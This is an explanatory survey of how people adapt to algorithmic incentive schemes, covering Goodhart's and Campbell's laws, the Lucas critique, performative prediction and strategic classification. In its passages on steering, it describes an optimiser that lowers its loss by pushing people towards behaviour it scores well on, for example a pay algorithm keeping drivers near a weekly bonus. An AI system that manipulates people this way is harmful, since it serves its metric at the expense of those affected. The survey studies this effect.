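# When AI systems set incentives for people who adapt to them

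## Background: how people change the problem an AI system is solving

AI systems set fares for ride-hailing drivers, credit scores for borrowers and rankings for people who make videos. Each of these is an *incentive scheme*, a rule that ties money, access or attention to people's observed behaviour. People work out, at least roughly, what the scheme rewards and change their behaviour in response. The system then learns from data on this changed behaviour. Economists and social scientists described parts of this feedback decades before machine learning was widely used, and their results still explain much of what goes wrong.

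Ride-hailing fares are a simple example of this loop. An Uber fare consists of a base cost and a surge fee, which rises when the app registers too few available drivers for the passengers who want a ride. The fee is meant to bring more drivers out and persuade some passengers to wait. Drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, reportedly found that they could cause the surge themselves. They switched off their apps together in the evening, the algorithm registered a shortage, and they switched back on when the fare had gone up. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) checked these reports against fare data in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*. The pricing formula had worked as designed, but the number of drivers online no longer reflected the number at the airport.

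Uber and its pricing algorithm together are the *optimiser* here, meaning an AI system and the organisation that runs it, which choose a rule to score well on a stated objective. The number of drivers online is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that the optimiser uses in place of its real target. Switching off the app is a *strategic response*, a change in behaviour that people make because of the rule.

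### Why ordinary machine learning misses the loop

A lender's machine-learning system learns from records of past loans. Each record lists features of a borrower, such as income and existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. The system picks, from a large family of possible rules, the one with the lowest average error, or *loss*, on those records. Engineers then test the rule on records that they held back. The test is informative about next year's applicants only if they resemble last year's. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the standard mathematical formulation of machine learning assumes this resemblance, because it treats the process that generates the data as fixed, whatever the model predicts. The assumption is harmless for software that classifies galaxies, since its predictions don't affect them.

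*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes at least two ways that a bank's use of a model to predict loan defaults can change the data. A high predicted risk can lead the bank to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers can also change their payment patterns to suit the model, after which the correlations in the historical records no longer hold. Only in the second case is anyone trying to influence the model. Navigation apps can also shift the data without anyone intending it. If an app predicts that a country road is the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers may take it to cause a traffic jam. Theorists describe how the data depend on the deployed rule with a function called the *distribution map*.

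The worry goes back at least to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not succeed because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it described.

### Leaders, followers and best responses

Game theorists model this interaction as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes the usual version for algorithms. The rule-setter announces a decision rule without knowing the features of the person who will face it. That person, the agent, considers the rule and their own features, then chooses which features to present. The agent's *best response* is the choice that gives them the most value after subtracting the cost of the change.

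Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 700. Approval is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and an applicant can buy extra points for $20 each, say by opening credit accounts they don't need. Buying fewer than 50 points costs less than approval is worth, so everyone with an original score above 650 gets the loan. A lender that anticipates this when choosing its rule will set the cut-off at 750. Then only applicants with an original score above 700 will reach the cut-off, and the lender approves the people it wanted to approve.

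That arithmetic treats every point gained as *gaming*, a response that raises the proxy without raising what the proxy stands for. A response that raises both is *improvement*. In Podimata's example of college admissions, one applicant switches schools to get a higher class rank and another studies harder. Both look stronger on paper, but only the one who studied is better prepared. The difference is causal, because studying changes how well the student will do, while class rank is only correlated with it. An optimiser given only the higher number may be unable to tell gaming from improvement.

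The lending example also assumes that applicants know the rule and can do the calculation. Most of the theoretical literature makes the same assumption, but Podimata notes that real agents seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them. People without it learn by trial and error and tell each other what works. In 2017 the University of Warwick described research on Uber drivers that included a forum post telling others to "stay logged off until surge", which drivers could do without knowing Uber's formula.

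Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, found that when a decision-maker and the people it evaluates both learn, their relative speeds determine who leads and who follows. If a lender retrains its model every night while borrowers change their habits over months, the lender uses each new model to respond to what borrowers are already doing. The borrowers then lead and the lender follows, even though the lender publishes the rules. In some standard settings, this reversal can leave both sides better off.

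### What economists and social scientists already knew

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily in the past. By 1975 many of these measures no longer tracked income reliably, and the ones the banks had picked did worst. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is now called *Goodhart's law*, and most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

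Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, later called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The warning gives no way to tell which measures will fail, how fast, or by how much. Goodhart added that the authority that sets a target wants to be seen to hit it, so it has a reason to overlook manipulation of the figures by the people it regulates. A company that reports rising engagement to its investors has a similar incentive.

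The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated *Campbell's law* in the same decade: the more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative social indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the social process it was meant to monitor. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose fees depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became useless as evidence of learning, which is Goodhart's point, and the lessons also got worse, which is what Campbell's law adds.

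Neither law explains why people's behaviour shifts. Robert Lucas gave a reason in 1976, in an argument now called the *Lucas critique*. Economists at the time fitted statistical models to past data and used them to simulate untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas objected that the fitted coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so the coefficients change when the policy does.

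One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. Suppose that sellers see the price of their own goods rise and cannot tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are going up. They will produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected:

output = trend + *k* × (inflation − expected inflation)

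As long as everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, each extra point of inflation in the data comes with *k* more units of output. A government that relies on this relationship and permanently raises inflation to 6 per cent will get a brief boom. Once sellers expect 6 per cent, the term in brackets returns to zero and output returns to its trend. In Lucas's derivation, *k* itself also shrinks as the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers can then infer less about their own market from a rise in price.

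Lucas granted that the economic models of his time forecast well over short periods, but argued that this success did not show they could predict the effects of a policy change. The same argument applies to an optimiser that tests a new pay rule on records collected under the old one. Lucas also thought that economists had a better chance of forecasting how people would respond to a rule change that everybody discussed and understood than to a series of unannounced decisions. Platforms that adjust their algorithms often and without announcement make it harder for themselves to forecast how people will respond.

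Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas all describe a measure or a model that stops being accurate. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that paying people according to a measure can do damage even when the measure is perfectly accurate. They started from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests capture basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, which also take time to teach.

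Suppose a teacher spends *d* hours a week drilling for the test and *r* hours on reasoning, which the test does not cover. Teachers do some of both without a bonus because they care about the work. The teacher's personal benefit, in invented units, is 6*d* + 6*r* − ½*d*² − ½*r*² − ½*dr*. The first hours are satisfying and later ones are tiring. The last term makes an hour of either task more tiring the more time the teacher spends on the other. With a bonus of *b* for each hour of drill, the teacher will choose hours so that more time on either task brings no further gain, which means *d* + ½*r* = 6 + *b* and *r* + ½*d* = 6. Suppose also that an hour of reasoning is worth three times as much to the pupils as an hour of drill.

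| Bonus per hour of drill | Hours of drill | Hours of reasoning | Total hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With the largest bonus, the teacher works 50% longer and does three times as much of the tested activity, but the pupils get 25% less of what the school wanted for them. Nobody has cheated, and the pupils do know more of the basics. This still counts as gaming as defined above, because the scores were meant to represent education as a whole.

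Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a harsher result, for a worker who minds only the total number of hours and not how they are split between tasks. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care or courtesy. Any payment for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on it more rewarding than an hour of care, so the builder spends no time on care. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even for a builder who does not mind financial risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

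The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can raise effort on both, which strengthens the case for paying it. An employer can also divide the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on a flat wage. An optimiser that sets pay for a whole job from a few recorded quantities doesn't check whether the tasks compete or whether they could be divided, unless someone builds in those checks.

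### Gaming, exploitation and adaptation

In the airport example, drivers game the rule by staging a shortage. This harms the optimiser and anyone who relies on the proxy, including the passengers who pay for the shortage. Most of the older literature is about this kind of case and treats the rule-setter as the injured party.

The optimiser can also exploit people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a model whose predictions affect behaviour can achieve a low loss either by predicting people well as they are or by pushing them towards behaviour on which it scores better. The second is *steering*, which means lowering loss or raising reward by changing people rather than by predicting or serving them better. For example, a pay algorithm might find that drivers accept worse offers when they are close to a weekly bonus, and learn to keep them close to one. Each driver could respond as sensibly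 as possible and still end up poorer. But changing people's behaviour is not objectionable in itself. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and want those predictions to turn out wrong.

In other cases, both sides adapt until the gain disappears. A country road recommended by a navigation app is faster only until enough drivers follow the advice, and then it is no faster than the main road, even though no one has cheated. Researchers who measured only the first hour would find a benefit that was gone by the second, so the length of a study can determine its result.

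Real episodes can move between these cases. After reports of the switch-offs in Washington, Uber capped the surge fee, but Schröder and colleagues still recorded repeated evening surges, now all of the same height. The drivers kept only part of their gain.

Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a bonus must backfire if tasks compete in a certain way, but not how often real jobs fit those assumptions. Experiments can show that a rule changed behaviour, because the experimenter decides who faces which rule. But they are usually short, the stakes are often small, and a trial on a few hundred drivers will miss effects that appear only once every driver in the city has adapted. Records of deployed systems cover real stakes at full scale, but the rules change alongside much else, which makes their effects hard to isolate, and the companies hold most of the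 data. Schröder and colleagues, for example, had fares from 137 routes around the world but no count of the drivers online at any of them. They could identify places where fares moved as in Washington, but could not confirm from the fares alone that drivers in those places had switched off their apps.

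## Theory: predictions that change what they predict

Morgenstern's claim that a public economic forecast must defeat itself had no formal answer for 26 years. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of their own forecast. Suppose a candidate would win 75% of the vote if pollsters predicted no support at all, and each point of predicted support lowers the result by half a point because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 45%, a forecast of 40% produces 55%, and a forecast of 50% comes true.

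Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the general argument with a drawing of a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result. So if the result changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast comes true. If voters all react at once when the forecast passes 50%, the line can jump over the diagonal, and there may be no such forecast.

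This argument covers a single number published to everyone. A lender's system makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and the rules it can choose from are usually too limited to fit everyone perfectly. Applicants can change both their features and whether they repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to such systems and gave the field its name.

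### Stable rules and optimal rules

Let θ stand for the settings of a rule, such as the weights in a credit score, and let D(θ) be the distribution map introduced above: the population data that result when the optimiser deploys θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the rule does on one person's record z. The *performative risk* is the rule's average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

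The rule appears twice in this formula, so a new θ changes the data as well as the loss on each record.

A rule θ is *performatively stable* if no other rule has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that θ produces when deployed. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower performative risk, which is a rule's loss on the data it produces itself. An optimiser can check for stability by collecting records under the current rule and seeing whether any other rule fits them better. It can't check for optimality this way, because the records don't show how people would behave under rules that haven't been deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers for this reason.

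Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the prediction itself shifts the odds:

P(Y = 1) = ½ + (μ + εθ)X

prediction = ½ + θX

To apply the example to lending, let X = +1 for borrowers with a long credit history and X = −1 for those with a short one, and let Y = 1 if the loan is repaid. Then μ is the difference that credit history makes on its own, and ε is the strength of the feedback from the higher interest rates that the bank charges people it expects to default. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

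A bank that starts with θ = 0 predicts that everyone has a 50% chance of repaying. But 60% of the long-history borrowers repay and 40% of the others do, so the best fit to the first data is θ = 0.1. Deploying that rule moves the repayment rates to 63% and 37%, and the next fit is 0.13. The one after that is 0.139, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. This is the stable point, where predictions match repayment rates exactly and retraining changes nothing.

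The optimal rule is somewhere else, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The reason becomes visible when the squared loss is split in two. Write q for μ + εθ, so that the true probability is ½ + qX. The average loss is then

(¼ − q²) + (q − θ)²

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong ones.

| Rule | Predicted repayment, long history | Actual repayment, long history | Actual repayment, short history | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from wrong probabilities | Total loss |
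|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (start) | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| θ = 0.143 (stable) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| θ = 0.25 (optimal) | 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The optimal rule's predicted probabilities are wrong for both groups. It still has the lowest loss, because its exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the groups' outcomes, which makes those outcomes easier to predict. In the lending version, part of the gain comes from borrowers with a short history who would have repaid under the stable rule but default under the optimal one.

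This is steering, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it formally. If φ is the rule in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

An optimiser lowers the first term by learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and the term in brackets by steering. When the bank moves from the stable rule to the optimal one, the first term rises from 0.2296 to 0.2411 and the term in brackets contributes −0.0161. The whole improvement therefore comes from steering, and an engineer who tested the optimal rule on records collected under the stable rule would reject it. How much an optimiser can gain by steering depends on its *performative power*, which measures how far a platform can change its participants' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

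Feedback doesn't always make the stable rule differ from the optimal one. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) describe an app that predicts travel times, where predicting a slow trip makes it faster because some drivers go elsewhere. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute of predicted delay diverts enough drivers to save half a minute. If the app predicts 42 minutes on a rainy day, the trip takes 36. If it then predicts 36, the trip takes 39. With repeated updates, the forecasts approach 38 minutes, which is exactly right. No rule can beat a forecast with no error, so the stable rule is also optimal. The coin example differs because its outcomes are partly random, so steering them can reduce the uncertainty.

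### When retraining settles down

Retraining reached a stable rule in both examples. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it always does if three quantities are in the right proportion.

The first is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, ε. If two rules differ by one unit, the populations they produce differ by at most ε. This difference is the average distance people's records would have to move to turn one population into the other. Similar rules therefore get similar responses. A low ε can mean that few people respond or that many respond slightly.

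The *smoothness* of the loss, β, limits how much a change in one person's record can alter the correction that record makes to the model. If a borrower closes one account, the fit should change only a little.

The *strong convexity* of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one. People's data clearly single out one rule when γ is high, but very different rules can fit the data almost equally well when γ is near zero. A small change in behaviour can then make the optimiser switch from one rule to another.

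The proof traces how a change in the rule affects the next round of retraining. If the rule changes by one unit, the population shifts by at most ε. That shift changes the correction by at most βε, which moves the best-fitting rule by at most βε/γ. When ε is below γ/β, βε/γ is less than one, so each update is smaller than the one before and the rule converges on a single stable point. In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to that point to 30% of what it was, so three rounds remove more than 97% of the original distance.

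Only ε depends on how people behave. The optimiser chooses the loss and can raise γ by adding a penalty for extreme settings, but this makes the rule respond less to the data.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and people respond weakly, with y = 0.01θ. Starting from θ = 0.5, y is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1, and retraining flips θ between these extremes forever. This happens however weak the response is, because the loss has no curvature in θ and so its minimum is at an extreme whenever y is not zero.

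Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the limit γ/β also applies to systems that adjust a rule a little at a time instead of refitting it from scratch. The optimiser can still usefully choose how often to release an update. In their simulations, releasing one after every new record worked better when people responded weakly, and collecting many records between releases worked better when people responded strongly.

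### A stable rule can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if retraining converges, the stable rule it reaches is close to an optimal one when people respond weakly (small ε) and the loss is strongly curved (large γ). Every stable rule lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a person's record changes.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that this bound can be too loose to be informative. Their counterexample is abstract, but θ can naturally be read as how heavily a platform promotes some type of video, from 0 to 1. Promotion creates an audience, so interest is z = 0.75θ. The loss is the cost of promotion minus the gain from it, ½θ² − θz, so a negative loss is a profit.

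Suppose the platform begins with full promotion. Interest is then 0.75, and the promotion level that best fits it is also 0.75. On the existing data, cutting promotion to that level improves the loss from −0.25 to −0.28. But the cut lowers interest to 0.56, and the loss under the new rule is actually −0.14. The platform retrains and cuts promotion again, and continues until it promotes nothing and earns nothing. This stable rule, θ = 0, has the highest performative risk of all the rules, while full promotion had the lowest.

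The example satisfies every condition of the convergence theorem, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. The distance bound is 1.5, which is more than the full length of the scale, one unit. On a wider scale, the loss from settling at the stable point has no upper limit.

Miller and colleagues traced the problem to a second threshold, γ/2β, which is half the first. Below it, if averaging two rules does no more harm than averaging the two populations they would produce, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so an optimiser can find the lowest point by trying small changes and keeping those that help. Between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining still converges, but the rule it converges on may be the worst available. An engineer who checked only whether the updates were getting smaller could not tell which side of γ/2β the system was on.

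To find the optimal rule, an optimiser has to anticipate people's responses. Miller and colleagues propose that it first deploy a range of rules to estimate the distribution map, and then choose the rule with the lowest estimated risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more efficient search that uses the whole dataset each deployment yields. The optimiser can calculate how any untried rule would have done on that dataset, so it is uncertain only about how much people would change in response to the rule. Both methods require experimenting on people, sometimes with rules that turn out to be bad for them, and the optimiser's eventual gain may come mostly from steering them.

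### Correct predictions that are no use

All of this assumed that people respond smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where they don't, which can be applied to the navigation app. Suppose the app predicts the chance θ that a country road will jam tonight. If θ is at least one half, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If θ is lower, they take it and it jams. An app that retrains on the latest evening will alternate between predicting 0 and 1, and no prediction is stable.

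If the app instead fits its prediction to every evening so far, the wild swings soon stop. Starting from 0, it predicts 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and stays close to one half from then on.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that something similar happens very generally with *no-regret learners*. The average payoff of a no-regret learner ends up about as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Many standard training methods have this property when the loss is convex (it never curves downwards). If an optimiser trains with such a method and then picks at random among the rules it has used, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single rule would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because the no-regret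 guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the data to make the learner do badly, and so it also holds when people adapt for their own reasons.

Allowing mixtures makes a large difference, because finding a single stable rule can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. But the guarantee for mixtures depends on the loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least a quarter of a unit. Large neural networks have losses that are not convex in their settings, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

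The stable app is also useless to a driver choosing a route, because it gives about a 50% chance of a jam every evening and the road jams on about half of them. Forecasters call a prediction *calibrated* if, among all the cases given a 70% chance, about 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an optimiser can always find calibrated predictions efficiently when predictions influence outcomes but not people's features, even if small changes in a prediction cause sudden jumps in how people respond. This answers Morgenstern more completely than the 1954 argument did, but Perdomo also shows that calibrated predictions can still be the worst possible ones.

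In Perdomo's example, the event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is one half or less, and *p* − 0.01 if it is more. A forecaster who alternates at random between one half and a number slightly above it is right on average and passes any continuous statistical test of calibration to within a tiny margin. The forecaster's squared loss is ¼, the same as someone who knew nothing would get by always answering 50%. A forecaster who always predicts 0 makes the event happen only 1% of the time and has a loss of 0.01.

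So does a forecaster who always predicts 1, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a pupil's graduation, the two forecasters are equally accurate, but nearly every pupil graduates under the one that predicts 1 and almost none under the other. Performative risk measured by accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The example is artificial and can't show how often real systems get stuck this way. It does show that an auditor who sees only the data produced under a calibrated system could find nothing wrong with it, even if a different forecast would have led to much better outcomes.

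### Changing people and learning about them

So far the optimiser has been able to observe the whole population, but in practice companies and agencies try a system on some people before giving it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Performative Learning Theory* what such a trial can reveal when the people in it react to the predictions.

They found that the more people in the trial change because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that a model trained on those people will work for anybody else. In the worst case, the trial is misleading. For example, drivers in San Francisco might trust a routing app and behave as it predicts, so the app appears to work, but drivers in the rest of the Bay Area then do the opposite of what it predicts.

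Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of the effect with German employment records. Many public employment services predict which newly registered job seekers will be out of work for a long time, and offer scarce training places to those at highest risk. If the training works, it makes the predictions wrong. The researchers used records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. They refitted a model on the changed records and calculated an upper limit on how much worse it might do on the wider population than on its training data. The limit was 0.3, on an error scale where a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69. Ordinary sampling error contributed 0.01 of this, and the changes in 3% of the sample contributed the other 0.29.

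They then simulated an agency that trains between 1% and 50% of job seekers, assuming the training always works. The guarantee weakened as the agency trained more people.

These numbers are upper limits on the model's error, which may have been much smaller. The exercise is meant as an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Populations that do the exact opposite of a trial group are presumably also rare. Still, the result means that an agency cannot assume from a successful trial that a wider launch will succeed, and the problem gets worse the more the trial benefits its participants.

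Their practical advice is also hard to reconcile with retraining. For a population that has not yet met the system, the original model has the best guarantee, and the later data are most useful for estimating how strongly people will react. Retraining fits the rule to people who have already adapted, which helps if the optimiser will keep dealing with the same people.

### How the assumptions compare with real behaviour

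Smooth responses are doubtful wherever an organisation acts on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils can get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed line, so two nearly identical predictions can lead to different treatment. If pupils' predictions are well spread out, moving the line slightly changes the treatment of only a few, and the population as a whole may still respond smoothly. The jump in treatment is most damaging when many predictions are close to the line, or when everyone gets the same forecast, as on the country road.

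In the basic theory, D(θ) also depends only on the current rule, so it ignores the effects of earlier rules and the time people take to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, whereas borrowers could take years to learn what a new credit model rewards.

A delay in people's response can change which rule looks better. In the bank example, if repayment rates move only halfway to their new level in each period, switching from the stable rule to the optimal one raises the bank's loss in the first period from 0.2296 to 0.2330. The loss falls to 0.2290 in the second period and then declines towards 0.2250. A bank that ran a one-period trial would drop the rule that does better in the long run. Theorists have modelled this delay with a *transition map*, in which the next period's population depends on the current population as well as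 on the rule. Farina and Perdomo extended their stability result to people who react to the whole history of deployed rules. Neither extension gives the bank a way to work out how long to wait.

An optimiser can retrain without knowing the distribution map, but it needs some knowledge of the map to check ε against γ/β or to search for the optimal rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. To build one, researchers would have to deploy many rules on real people and wait for each response to settle, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers in this field therefore take a real dataset, such as credit records, and add a formula for how people respond, usually one in which everyone makes a best response. Such a simulation can confirm that a method works if people follow the formula, but it provides no evidence that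 they do.

The formal model also assumes that people react to the exact settings θ, although a borrower sees only a decision or an interest rate. In some later versions of the theory, responses depend only on the predictions people receive. This is more realistic, and it means that people respond identically to two models with identical outputs, even if the models are built differently.

Finally, the world changes for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds these outside changes to the model, so the stable and optimal rules can change from one period to the next. In a recession, the rule a lender is aiming for would keep changing, and the lender could easily mistake the recession's effects for a response to its own scores. Loan outcomes also arrive slowly, so the lender may be retraining on labels from a population that has since changed.

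### Whether a fixed point is the right goal

Miller and colleagues objected to stability because it can leave an optimiser with a high loss. Other critics object to judging a system by its predictive loss at all. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two medical cases that show why. In the first, a hospital model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. The model served its purpose even though its prediction was wrong. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction was right, and retraining on the resulting records would only confirm it.

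One response is to put the desired outcome into the loss, so that a death increases the loss whether or not the model predicted it. Fybish and Susnjak report a philosophical dispute over this, in which some people welcome the influence of predictions as a tool for good and others want modellers to correct for it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both positions unsatisfactory, because letting values shape a forecast can undermine its credibility, and removing its influence can lose real benefits.

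In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy to argue that organisations should respond to feedback with "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". They argue that a prediction system and the institution around it keep changing each other, so a rule that is optimal today may not be tomorrow. They would judge a system by whether its effects are better than those of the practice it replaced, and would give the people affected a say in what counts as better. In one of their examples, the developers of a system for reducing pretrial detention compared it with the court service's existing way of setting priorities.

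This is a better test of whether a system is worth having, and the mortality model would have failed it. It is hard to apply, because once the new system is running, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people under the old practice. The theory of fixed points is still useful, because many organisations retrain on whatever data come in without having chosen stability as a goal, and the theorems describe where that routine leads. In the promotion example, it leads to the worst rule available, even though each update improves the fit to the latest data.

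## Theory: people who change what an algorithm measures

The distribution map records how a population responds to a rule, but not why. *Strategic classification* derives the response from individuals' choices. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the model with an example about school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books would be a useful input to an admissions algorithm trained on past pupils. Parents who learned this could fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chances of admission.

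### Planning for the response

In the model, a person with features *x*, such as a credit score, can present different features *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). Their best response is the *x′* that maximises

benefit of the decision at *x′* − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

The rule-setter knows the cost function and picks the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once everyone has responded to it. In this model, every change counts as gaming, so a decision is a mistake if it is wrong for the person's original features.

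In the earlier loan example, applicants would buy up to 50 points, so the lender set its cut-off 50 points above the score it wanted. Suppose it wants a score of 600 and so requires 650. If approval is worth 1, each point costs 0.02. The lender's decisions are all correct, but an applicant who started at 620, and so already merited the loan, has to buy 30 points to get it. Those points cost 0.6, more than half the value of approval.

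Real systems use many features, and planning for every combination of changes could be very hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that it is manageable if, for instance, each set of features has a fixed difficulty and moving to a more difficult set takes effort equal to the difference. People who game a rule will choose the least difficult features it accepts, so only the difficulty of those features affects who games the rule. The lender can therefore replace any complicated rule with a single cut-off on difficulty, and use past records to find the best one. If the effort of changing features can follow any pattern, computer scientists know no fast way to get even close to the best rule.

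Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. When they simulated gaming, it outperformed a standard classifier even if their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong. Large errors would still matter. If a point actually cost 0.01 in the loan example, applicants would be willing to add up to 100 points, and the 650 cut-off would admit everyone who started at 550 or above. In a later field experiment in Kenya, researchers measured such costs instead of assuming them.

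### Who pays for the higher cut-off

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) objected that this earlier work counted only the rule-setter's mistakes. They defined the *social burden* of a rule as the minimum cost of getting a positive decision, averaged over the people who merit one. In the loan example, suppose original scores are spread evenly between 500 and 700.

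| Cut-off | Lowest original score approved | Applicants wrongly approved | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 | 25% | 0 |
| 625 | 575 | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| 650 | 600 | 0% | 0.25 |

Raising the cut-off to 625 halves the lender's mistakes and imposes a quarter of the full burden. Removing the other half of the mistakes imposes the remaining three quarters. Milli and colleagues proved that any lender more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a greater burden, provided that applicants must spend more to look like better borrowers. They recommend a cut-off between the two extremes. For example, an aid organisation with limited supplies cannot ignore false claims after a disaster, but it also shouldn't make victims spend heavily to prove their need.

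A lender that retrains on the altered scores may stop before it reaches 650. At a cut-off of 625, everyone who started between 575 and 625 has moved to exactly 625, and half of them are creditworthy. Refusing them all would create as many mistakes as it removed, so 625 is performatively stable, as is every higher cut-off up to 650. Applicants may therefore be better off with a lender that does not plan ahead.

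*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) showed that the burden is also uneven when some people find it harder to change their features. Suppose that half the applicants, group A, pay 0.02 a point as before. The other half, group B, pay 0.04 because they have less money, time or advice, so they will raise their scores by at most 25 points. The lender could classify everyone correctly by requiring 650 from group A and 625 from group B, but lenders can seldom set different standards for different social groups.

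With a cut-off of 650 for everyone, a member of group B who started at 620 would have to spend 1.2 to reach it, which is more than the loan is worth (1), and so goes without. A member of group A with the same original score spends 0.6 and gets the loan. With a cut-off of 625, the lender treats group B correctly but also approves members of group A who started as low as 575. With a cut-off between the two, it wrongly refuses some members of group B and wrongly approves some members of group A. Hu and colleagues proved that, at every cut-off a rational lender would choose in their model, everyone wrongly accepted comes from the low-cost group and everyone wrongly refused comes from the high-cost group. In this example the total number of mistakes is the same at every cut-off from 625 to 650, so a lender interested only in accuracy has no reason to care which group its mistakes hurt.

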